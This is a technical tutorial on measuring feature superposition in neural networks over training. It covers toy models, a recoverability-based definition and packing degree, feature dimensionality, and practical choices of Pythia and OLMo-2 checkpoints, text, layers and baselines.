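# Measuring superposition across training checkpoints

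## What superposition is and what would count as its degree

A neural network layer exhibits superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, proposed the idea to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Tracking superposition through training means estimating how tightly the network packs its features at successive checkpoints.

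A layer of m neurons turns each input into m numbers, its activations. Those numbers are the coordinates of a vector in a space of m dimensions, and a language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", and on each input it has a value, which is zero when the property is absent. The usual working assumption gives every feature a direction of its own in activation space. If x_i is the value of feature i and W_i its direction, the activation vector for d features is

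h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_dW_d.

The assumption is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites good evidence that some concepts behave this way. Simple linear classifiers can read these concepts off the activations, and adding a concept's direction to the activations changes the model's output accordingly. The survey also lists representations that do not fit the assumption.

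A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, projecting h onto W_i returns exactly x_i. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the projection returns x_i plus interference, a false signal of x_j(W_i·W_j) from each active feature j whose direction overlaps W_i.

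Two facts limit the harm from interference. First, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a wide layer can hold many features with only slight overlap between any two. Second, a feature causes interference only when it is active, and most features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active. For example, few tokens in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King, and fewer still also express another feature that shares the same direction.

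### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its present form with a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list x of d synthetic feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and d columns, m being smaller than d, compresses the list to h = Wx, so that column W_i is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again, and the output is

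x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a learned bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with the error on feature i weighted by an importance I_i.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network stores the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only the two most important features at every level of sparsity.

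The loss explains the difference. For the linear version Elhage and colleagues write it, up to constants, as

Σ I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j·W_i)².

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. With two equally important features and a single dimension, storing one and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both at full length in opposite directions reduces the left-hand sum to 0 but raises the right-hand sum to 2, so the linear network gains nothing by sharing the dimension. If a ReLU is added and only one feature is active, the interference on the other feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and sharing adds no loss. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive interference too.

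The remaining error comes from inputs where several features are active at once, which become rarer as sparsity (S) increases. With five features and S = 0.5, only about one in six non-empty inputs has a single active feature. At S = 0.9, four in five do.

Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. One simplification that has already proved important is that most of their features were independent, whereas words and topics tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of text. When the hidden layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, related words ended up with overlapping directions that helped reconstruction. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction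 of "Christmas". Filtering out interference requires weights whose squares add up to roughly d, while exploiting correlation requires only about m, so a penalty on weights favours exploiting correlation. Overlap between directions therefore does not directly measure harm, and a network may acquire more of it simply by learning which features occur together.

### A definition with two conditions

Elhage and colleagues proposed that a representation is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. Applied to every column of W, this criterion also classifies the dense case above as superposition, even though the network stores two features cleanly and drops the other three. Each dropped feature leaves a column of zeros in W, and one such column makes WᵀW non-invertible. A usable definition has to depend on whether the features can be recovered from the representation.

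The one adopted here comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, who took it over from Prieto and colleagues. It relies on a decoder, meaning any procedure that takes h and returns an estimate x̂_i of each feature's value. The quality of the estimate is

R²_i = 1 − E[(x_i − x̂_i)²] / Var[x_i],

where E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's mean. Given a tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition when it meets two conditions:

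- Overlap: the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recovery: a single decoder, from a stated class, reaches R² of at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

The most important classes are linear decoders, linear decoders followed by a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, and sparse solvers, which search for the smallest set of active features that accounts for h.

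A network can meet both conditions without having more features than dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a two-dimensional space. Their directions are well short of perpendicular, but a linear decoder can still read both features perfectly, because it can read "cat" along a line perpendicular to "happy" instead of the line on which the network writes "cat".

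For this reason Shi and colleagues add a number, the packing degree. It is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by m, which gives the number of recoverable features per dimension. For "cat" and "happy", it is 1. A layer that keeps its features perpendicular cannot exceed 1.

A layer that stores m features in exactly perpendicular directions scores 0 on this scale because it fails the overlap condition, but the same layer scores 1 if the directions tilt even slightly. A change from 0 to 1 between checkpoints may therefore mean almost nothing, and the informative values are those above 1.

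### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case that exceeds 1. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p = 1 − S and 0 otherwise, and the layer has one dimension. The network stores them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU decoder estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Estimate of x₁ | Estimate of x₂ | Probability |
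|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The decoder fails only on the last row, where the two features cancel. Its mean squared error on each feature is p², the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and so

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

That comes to 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. As the features get rarer, the decoder gets closer to recovering both perfectly from a single number.

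A linear decoder does worse. Its best possible score is the squared correlation between x₁ and h, which is exactly 1/2 for every p because h has twice the variance of x₁ and their covariance equals the variance of x₁. With a tolerance of 0.1 and p = 0.01, this one-dimensional layer has a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear decoder, even though the weights are identical. A poor score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

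The gap between linear readers and sparse solvers persists in wide layers. Suppose that at most k of the d features are active on any input. A classical result shows that a sparse solver can recover them all from a layer whose width is proportional to k·log(d/k). Garg and colleagues proved that a single linear map needs a width of nearly k² times a logarithmic factor, and that k²·log d suffices. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features thus roughly doubles the width a solver needs and roughly quadruples the width a linear reader needs. Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear reader barely helps. These results are consistent with the example above, because the bounds must hold for every permitted input, while R² is an average in which rare collisions count for little. A network's next layer reads through a linear map and an activation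 function, so a count made with a sparse solver may include features that the network cannot use.

The degree also depends on the data. With the same W = [1, −1] and tolerance of 0.1, but on text where each feature is active a fifth of the time, the ReLU decoder's R² drops to 0.75. No other decoder can reach 0.9, because h is the same when both features are active as when neither is. The packing degree therefore falls from 2 to 0, even though the network hasn't changed.

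Correlation distorts the count in the opposite direction. If two features always occur together, W = [1, 1] stores both in one dimension, and even a linear decoder recovers both without error. The packing degree is 2, but we could equally say that the layer holds one feature under two names, so we have to decide what counts as one feature before counting features per dimension.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

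Neurons are easy to observe, but polysemantic neurons aren't enough to establish superposition. Superposition would produce them, but so do other things, as another example from Shi and colleagues shows. In it, two features occupy two neurons, one each, so both neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single feature. Rotating the two feature directions by 45° changes the first neuron's activation to (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second's to (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so there is no interference, and rotating back restores the original values exactly. The rotation made the neurons polysemantic by changing the angles between the features and the neuron axes, but it didn't create superposition, because that depends on the angles among the features, which stayed the same.

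Rotation is only one way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) mention two more in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. Regularisation, a penalty during training that favours simpler solutions, can leave several features on one neuron by accident. Noise such as dropout, the random silencing of neurons in training, can make a network spread features over several neurons to protect against losing any one of them. A post titled *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds the possibility that the network does not represent the concept linearly. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A score for how polysemantic neurons are can therefore change during training because directions have rotated relative to the neurons,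 even if the packing of features has not changed.

### What a trained model leaves unknown

To measure superposition during training, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different training steps. They run the same text through each checkpoint and compare the resulting activations.

The most common tool for finding features in activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to rebuild the activations using only a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers treat each entry, called a latent, as an estimate of one feature.

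Computing the packing degree requires four things: the feature directions, the distribution of the feature values, a class of decoders and a tolerance. The experimenter can choose the decoders and the tolerance and hold them fixed across checkpoints. In the toy model, the experimenter also knows the distribution of the values, having generated them, and can read the directions from W. In a trained language model, both are unknown, and nobody has a list of the features or knows how many there are. As Bereska and colleagues observe, measures that rely on the true W can therefore be used only in toy models. One such measure is feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself.

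An SAE does not establish how many features a model has, because the experimenter chooses the size of its dictionary. Shi and colleagues quote a caution from the makers of one large public collection of SAEs that 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Every measure available for a real model is therefore a proxy for the number of readable features per dimension. Proxies such as the overlap among estimated directions or the spread of activity over latents should vary with that number, but they can also change from one checkpoint to the next when it does not.

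## Choosing checkpoints, text, layers and baselines

Before computing a proxy for superposition, an experimenter has to choose which checkpoints to load, what text to run through them, where in the network to record activations, and what to compare the results with. A poor choice can hide a real change in superposition or make one appear where there is none.

### Checkpoints

Studies of training often use Pythia, a family of open language models. The research group EleutherAI trained all sizes on the same text collection, the Pile, in the same order. The number in a name such as Pythia-160M is the model's parameter count. Each training run has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a whole run covers about 300 billion.

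At a given step, models of every size have therefore seen the same amount of text, but they have not made the same progress. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) point out in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the peak learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is five times higher for the three smallest models they studied than for Pythia-1.4B.

Measuring all 154 checkpoints usually takes too much storage and compute. The files take up 24 GB for Pythia-70M and 436 GB for Pythia-1.4B, and the measurement itself often requires far more resources than the storage. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for every checkpoint and layer, 56 in total for seven checkpoints of two models. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) covered 32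 checkpoints by using a crosscoder, an SAE variant that reads many checkpoints at once. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) needed only one pass of each document through the network, and used 19 checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Selection | Steps 0 to 1,000 | Steps 1,001 to 10,000 | Later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
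| All public Pythia checkpoints | 12 | 9 | 133 | 154 |
| Ge and colleagues | 12 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Song and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Stecher and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The first column matters most because much happens before step 1,000, and some of it reverses. Song and colleagues plotted the activations of Pythia-1.4B by how easily a document can be told from the others and how many dimensions its tokens spread over. At step 0, the deeper layers lay in the region that fully trained models occupy. By step 256 almost none of their states were there, and at step 512 the great majority were back. Comparing only steps 0 and 1,000 would have suggested that nothing had moved. Ge and colleagues likewise found that features present in the untrained network dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128.

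An SAE count can also change little while the features change a lot. Stecher and colleagues counted 3,327 live latents in Pythia-160M at step 0 and 3,198 at step 1,000, a difference of 4%. But Ge and colleagues found that around step 1,000 most feature directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Step 1,000 is also an awkward choice for the first trained checkpoint because the learning rate is still rising then, as warm-up lasts for the first 1,430 steps.

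Even Pythia's full schedule has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so nobody can tell from the public files whether the jump that Song and colleagues found took ten steps or two hundred. Narrowing it down would require a new training run that saves checkpoints more often.

Logarithmic spacing suits a first pass because change per step slows greatly as training goes on. It leaves wide gaps late in the run, but these are easy to fill. If a measure differs between steps 80,000 and 120,000, for example, it can also be computed at the 39 checkpoints between them.

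OLMo-2, a model family from the research institute AI2, has a much longer training run than Pythia. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used intermediate checkpoints of its 1B and 7B models spanning about 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times Pythia's total. Late in the 7B run, they saw signs of further expansion and contraction in the number of dimensions the activations use. OLMo-2 also differs from Pythia in its training text, normalisation method and learning-rate schedule, so a pattern found in both families is less likely to be a quirk of one recipe. Pythia is the safer choice for studying the first thousand steps because it has eleven checkpoints before step 1,000.

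### Defective files

Wang and colleagues found that the public Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 holds weights from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other, but those in the file between them differ from both. The error dates from the first upload, and users cannot repair it. It removes one data point from a measure computed on single checkpoints, and two from a measure that compares neighbouring checkpoints. Wang and colleagues had to discard a longer stretch because their method looks back over five updates.

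The same comparison works as a general test wherever checkpoints are evenly spaced. For three consecutive checkpoints with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, compute

r = 2‖w₃ − w₁‖ / (‖w₂ − w₁‖ + ‖w₃ − w₂‖).

If training moves steadily in one direction, r is close to 2. If successive movements are unrelated and of similar length, r is about 1.4, and if they partly cancel, it is lower. If the middle checkpoint doesn't belong in the sequence, both distances in the denominator are large while the numerator stays small, so r falls far below its value at neighbouring steps. A distance of exactly zero between two checkpoints means a file has been duplicated.

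Loss is a weaker check. The published loss logs come from the training run, so they would look normal whatever the checkpoint files contained. Recomputing the loss from each file will catch corrupted weights but may not catch an intact model from another run.

Pythia-1B is a poor choice for comparisons across model sizes. It is the only Pythia model that EleutherAI trained in bfloat16, and it has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models each have 24.

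### Text

Every checkpoint should process the same tokens. As the two-feature example showed, the packing degree can change with the text alone, so using different text at each checkpoint could change the curve. Using the same text also makes the comparison more precise, because the experimenter can compare two checkpoints document by document, which cancels much of the variation between documents.

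The text should also be held out, meaning the model did not train on it. Later checkpoints have been trained on more of the training set, so a change measured on training text could reflect memorised passages. Stecher and colleagues drew 20,000 token positions, with a fixed random seed, from a part of the Pile that Pythia had not trained on.

Tokens with unusually large activations can dominate a measure based on variance. Song and colleagues dropped the first 16 positions and the last position of each document, and then any token whose activation vector was more than eight times as long as the median. But outliers grow and shrink during training. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues recorded a largest single activation of 301 at step 10,000, 655 at step 40,000 and 283 at the end. A cut-off applied separately at each checkpoint can therefore remove different tokens each time,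 even if the documents are the same. Dropping a token from every checkpoint if it exceeds the cut-off at any of them keeps the sample identical.

The amount of text needed depends on the measure. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features by weighting each SAE latent by its share of total activation, and found that this count settled after about 20,000 samples on the final checkpoint of Pythia-70M. Rare latents add little to the weighted count, which was only 5,600 in one layer where 21,000 latents were active at some point. The 20,000-sample figure doesn't apply to a plain count of latents, which keeps rising as more text brings in rarer features. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has a 14% chance of never appearing among 20,000 randomly drawn tokens, and a feature active on one token in 100,000 has an 82% chance.

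A threshold can exclude rare features however large the sample is. Stecher and colleagues counted a latent as live only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which rules out most names and specialised topics. A network can pack these sparse features together with the least interference, but a stable count under this rule is only weak evidence about them.

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations use. Measuring it requires a sample several times larger than the layer's width, because N vectors span at most N dimensions. The width is 512 in Pythia-70M and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B. Li and colleagues used the last token of each of 15,000 sequences, up to 512 tokens long. Their curve for OLMo-2 1B kept its shape when they varied the number and length of the sequences and when they used other datasets.

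Bereska and colleagues tested convergence only on a finished model. Activations at step 0 or step 1,000 are distributed differently, so measurements there may need more text to converge. It is worth doubling the sample at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint to see whether the result changes.

### Layers

Pythia and OLMo-2 are transformers, which pass each token's vector through a series of blocks. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. A block consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately and contains the neurons.

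Scoring neurons for polysemanticity requires their activations inside the MLP. For the other measures, the residual stream is a reasonable default because it carries all the input to later blocks, but a change at one depth may originate in any earlier block. Recording what a single MLP adds to the stream locates the change more precisely.

"MLP" can refer to the layer's hidden neurons or its output, and the choice changes any ratio of features to dimensions. Bereska and colleagues report about 10,000 effective features in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, which they give as 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio implies a width of about 500, which fits the MLP's 512-dimensional output, not its 2,048 hidden neurons. Dividing by 2,048 would give a ratio of about 5. They also found different levels of superposition in the MLPs, the residual stream and attention, so the recording site has to stay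 the same across checkpoints.

Studies differ in how many layers they cover. Ge and colleagues used one middle layer per model, Stecher and colleagues used four points along the residual stream, and Song and colleagues used every block except the last, whose output is closely tied to the vocabulary. Li and colleagues relied mainly on the last layer after checking that intermediate layers went through the same stages.

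Results from Pythia-160M show why several layers should be measured and each plotted separately. Stecher and colleagues found that the number of live latents in layer 11, the last, fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Over the same period, layer 2 gained latents and layers 5 and 8 lost about a fifth of theirs. Layer 11 accounted for 70% of the drop in the four-layer total. A study of only the middle layer would have missed the collapse, and a study of only the last layer might have mistaken it for a property of the whole network. A total can also hide changes within layers. Between steps 0 and 1,000 it stayed nearly constant because losses in layers 2 and 5 offset gains in layers 8 and 11.

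### Baselines

The untrained network gives a measure's value before any learning. Pythia's step 0 is the best baseline because it has the model's actual starting weights. Randomising a network oneself is riskier because the result depends on how large the random weights are. Song and colleagues built 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside the blocks of trained models. The tokens of a document mostly varied along few dimensions when the random weights were small, and along many when they were large. The choice of scale could therefore make the same trained model look high-dimensional or low-dimensional by comparison. Song and colleagues' networks also kept the trained input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first block, whereas at step 0 the embeddings are random too.

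Random directions show how much overlap arises by chance. The average squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so a typical cosine is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.022 at 2,048. If the measure uses the largest overlap, the random baseline needs the same number of directions as well as the same width. At a width of 768, the closest pair among 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13, and the closest among 10,000 about 0.2.

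A more demanding baseline keeps more of the structure of the data. Stecher and colleagues looked at pairs of latents in different layers of Pythia-410M where one was active mostly on tokens that also activated the other. The typical cosine between their directions was 45 times that of random pairs of latents, 12 times that of random pairs from the same two layers, and 4.3 times that of pairs from those layers without this activation pattern. A claim that directions overlap "more than chance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

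A second training seed shows whether a change comes from the model design or from one particular run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, with the data in different orders. The runs were largely stable but included some outliers, so a general claim should not rest on a single run. The collapse in layer 11 of Pythia-160M is an obvious result to check across seeds. The comparison should use summary curves, because neuron 40 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 40 in another.

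Two SAEs trained on identical activations from different random seeds can give different counts, so SAE training needs repeating with different seeds on the same checkpoint. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from independent initialisations, the number of long-lived latents varied by up to 12%, so a 5% difference in that count between two checkpoints would be uninformative. The uncertainty due to the text can be estimated by resampling whole documents. Resampling single tokens would understate it because tokens from one document resemble each other.

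### A protocol

1. Choose the measures and recording sites, including at least an early, a middle and a late layer, and write down the width that goes into each ratio.
2. Download steps 0, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, then roughly each doubling up to 143,000. Add the remaining early checkpoints if the measure is cheap. Test the files against their neighbours.
3. Fix a list of held-out documents and token positions, and apply the same exclusions at every checkpoint.
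4. Double the sample at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint until the result stops moving.
5. Fix the numerical precision and every SAE setting, including dictionary size and training text.
6. Compute the untrained and random baselines, and repeat the measurement with at least three measuring seeds at two or more checkpoints.
7. Compute the curves layer by layer. Record the loss and the average length of the activation vectors alongside them, since a change in activation scale can alter an SAE count by itself.
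8. Where a change exceeds the spread between measuring seeds, add the checkpoints in between and repeat the measurement on a second training run.

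## Measuring feature dimensionality when the features are known

In the toy model the columns of W are the feature directions, so an experimenter can calculate how much they overlap at any training step without estimating anything. Elhage and colleagues did this with one number per feature, its feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)².

The dimensionality of feature i is D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all d features, including feature i. The numerator is the squared length of W_i, and the denominator adds up the squared components of all the feature vectors along W_i. If every other feature vector is orthogonal to W_i, only feature i's own term remains in the sum, so D_i = 1. Each vector that is not orthogonal to W_i raises the denominator and lowers D_i.

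Multiplying top and bottom by ‖W_i‖² gives an equal form without the unit vector:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

This form is easier to compute, by squaring every entry of WᵀW and then dividing each diagonal entry of the result by the sum of its row. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses it under the name "capacity" and sets it to 0 for a feature whose column in W is zero, where the fraction would otherwise be 0/0.

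Scherlis and colleagues point out that when the features are independent and have equal variance, D_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and the i-th entry of WᵀWx. This makes D_i the R² of a linear decoder that reads feature i along W_i. For the earlier pair W = [1, −1], D_i is 1/2, which is also the highest R² any linear decoder can achieve.

A ReLU decoder recovers that pair much more accurately when the features are sparse, but D_i stays at 1/2 because it depends only on W. This makes checkpoints easier to compare, since a change in the data alone cannot change the curve. But D_i measures only the overlap condition in the definition of superposition, so the experimenter has to test recovery separately.

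### Worked values and the limit on their sum

An antipodal pair consists of two features pointing in opposite directions. If both columns have length one, each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The two values add up to 1, the number of dimensions the pair occupies.

A regular pentagon puts five features in a plane. From any corner, two of the others lie at 72° (cosine 0.309) and two at 144° (cosine −0.809). The squared overlaps add up to

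1 + 2(0.0955) + 2(0.6545) = 2.5,

so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5 for each feature, and the five values add up to 2. Lengthening all five columns by the same factor leaves D unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The features clustered at the fractional values in this table:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
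|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In every row, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This is the most that a group can have on average, because the D_i of all features can never add up to more than m. Scherlis and colleagues proved this bound, and a short argument is enough to see why it holds. Let P be the matrix that projects a list of d feature values onto the row space of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

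‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ P_ii · Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

so D_i ≤ P_ii. The diagonal entries of P add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. The sum of the D_i reaches m when the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces and each group spreads evenly over its subspace, as the pairs and polygons above do.

The specific fractions are less general than the bound. Scherlis and colleagues studied a different toy model, whose hidden units square their inputs. There the features that share dimensions form one large group with little internal order, so D can take any value between 0 and 1. A smooth spread of D values is therefore as compatible with superposition as distinct clusters are. In the best solution, a small increase in D would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if the reduction would be larger than this even at D =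 1, and gets nothing if it would be smaller even at D = 0. Sharing occurs only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how far their values concentrate in rare large ones, exceeds 3, the figure for a normal distribution, as it easily does for sparse features.

Elhage and colleagues also used a cruder average,

D* = m / ‖W‖²_F,

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns. If represented features have length one and the others have length zero, ‖W‖²_F counts the represented features and D* is the number of dimensions per feature. Plotted against sparsity, D* stayed flat over a wide range at 1/2, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

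The shortcut fails when the column lengths differ from one. In the pentagon that minimises the loss when inputs are extremely sparse, the columns have length 1.17, because the network suppresses positive interference with a negative bias and compensates with longer columns. D* is then 2/(5 × 1.37) = 0.29, although each feature has a D of 0.4. The error can be much larger early in training. If all 400 columns start with length 0.1, ‖W‖²_F is 4 and D* is 7.5 dimensions per feature, which is meaningless. D_i does not have this problem because any scale factor shared by all the columns cancels.

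### What D_i leaves out

D_i squares the overlaps, so it does not distinguish features that point in opposite directions from features that point the same way. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the toy-model paper, for two features in one dimension with no bias. When both features are important and often active, the weights can settle near W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Both features then have D = 1/2, as in an antipodal pair, but no decoder can tell which is active. Checking the sign of W_i·W_j separates the two cases.

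The bias b can also change the network's output without affecting D_i. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found arrangements in which a feature keeps a column of length l but has a bias below −l². When only that feature is active, the ReLU's input is at most l² + b, which is negative, so the feature's output is zero. If the column has length one and an antipodal partner of the same length, D_i is 1/2 even though the network never reconstructs the feature. Training can stall in such arrangements, so they matter when measuring checkpoints.

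As with two features in one dimension, the model can fail to recover inputs with several active features, whatever the value of D. In the triangle, where D = 2/3, three equally active features cancel, so the layer's vector is the same as when no features are active.

Finally, the sum in the denominator has to include every feature, so D_i works only in toy models. If an experimenter knew only four of the five features in a pentagon, two of them would appear to have D = 0.42 and the other two D = 0.54, and the layer would look less crowded than it is.

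### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature through the training of a network that ended with all its features in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. This made them suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps. The plot covers a single network, and they presented it as a brief detour from their main subject, so it shows that such jumps can happen, but not how often.

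A second experiment used six features in three dimensions. The features were split into two sets of three, and those in the same set were always active together. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve. The network first learned a linear solution resembling principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. It later moved to a nonlinear solution with lower loss, usually an octahedron in which each feature sat opposite a feature from the other set.

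The average of D would not have shown that change. In an exact PCA solution, WᵀW is a projection P, so D_i = P_ii and the values sum to m, the number of dimensions. With six features in three dimensions, the average is therefore 1/2. It is also 1/2 when the features form an octahedron of three antipodal pairs, even though the octahedron stores all six features and PCA keeps three combinations of them and discards the rest.

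Chen and colleagues made the jumps easier to analyse by taking sparsity to its limit, where exactly one feature is active on each input. They derived an exact formula for the expected loss and proved that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so training can linger there. Their main case has six features:

| Arrangement | Features stored | D of each stored feature | Sum of D | Expected loss |
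|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 | 2 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.048 |

The number of stored features rises by 50% from the first row to the last, but the sum of D stays at 2 and the average over all six features stays at 1/3. Once a network packs its features efficiently, these summaries stay the same even if the number of stored features changes. It is better to plot D_i for each feature, or to count the features whose D_i and length both exceed a threshold.

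To see which arrangements training visits, Chen and colleagues started networks from a slightly perturbed square and trained them on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples. The loss plateaued at the values calculated for the critical points and dropped suddenly between plateaus. In one observed path, the square changed into a pentagon. They chose the starting point to make such transitions easy to observe, so the experiment does not establish that a network with ordinary random weights passes through a square first. Plateaus at the same loss values also dominated another 400 runs that started from a wider range of weights.

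The loss can drop without a change in D. In some networks, after the pentagon had formed, the bias of the sixth, unstored feature rose to about 1/12, so its output was a small constant instead of zero. This lowers the expected loss from 0.069 to 0.062 without requiring any change in W.

The hexagon has a 30% lower loss than the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from one to the other. They did find the transition in a Bayesian setting, which considers how probable different weights are given n training examples. The most probable arrangement is the one with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ log n. L is the arrangement's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that increases as the arrangement pins down more of the network's parameters. The pentagon has λ = 7. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 because it also fixes two weights and a bias for the sixth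 feature, and each adds one half. The simpler pentagon is more probable when n is small, but as n grows, the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its extra complexity. The theory predicted the switch at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, they found it between 600 and 700.

A plateau in D may therefore mean that the optimiser is stuck, even though the data would support tighter packing. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional toy networks hard to optimise, and to get clean results they trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. For a study of training, keeping all the runs and reporting how many end in each arrangement is more informative.

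### Low values before any learning

At an early checkpoint, a low D may reflect nothing more than random weights. Since random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/m, the other d − 1 features add about (d − 1)/m to the 1 that each feature contributes to its own denominator. If all columns have the same length, this gives

D ≈ 1 / (1 + (d − 1)/m) = m / (m + d − 1).

Suppose a network has 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough to give each feature its own dimension. At step 0, before the network has learned anything, D is about 20/39 = 0.51 for each feature, almost the same as for an antipodal pair. If training then separates the features completely, D rises to 1, and the curve looks as if superposition had been present and then disappeared.

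With 400 features and 30 dimensions, each feature's D starts at about 30/429 = 0.07, so the sum over all features is already about 28, close to its maximum of 30. If training ends with 60 features in antipodal pairs and the other 340 dropped, D rises to 0.5 for the 60 and falls to 0 for the rest, but the average over all 400 barely changes, from 0.070 to 0.075.

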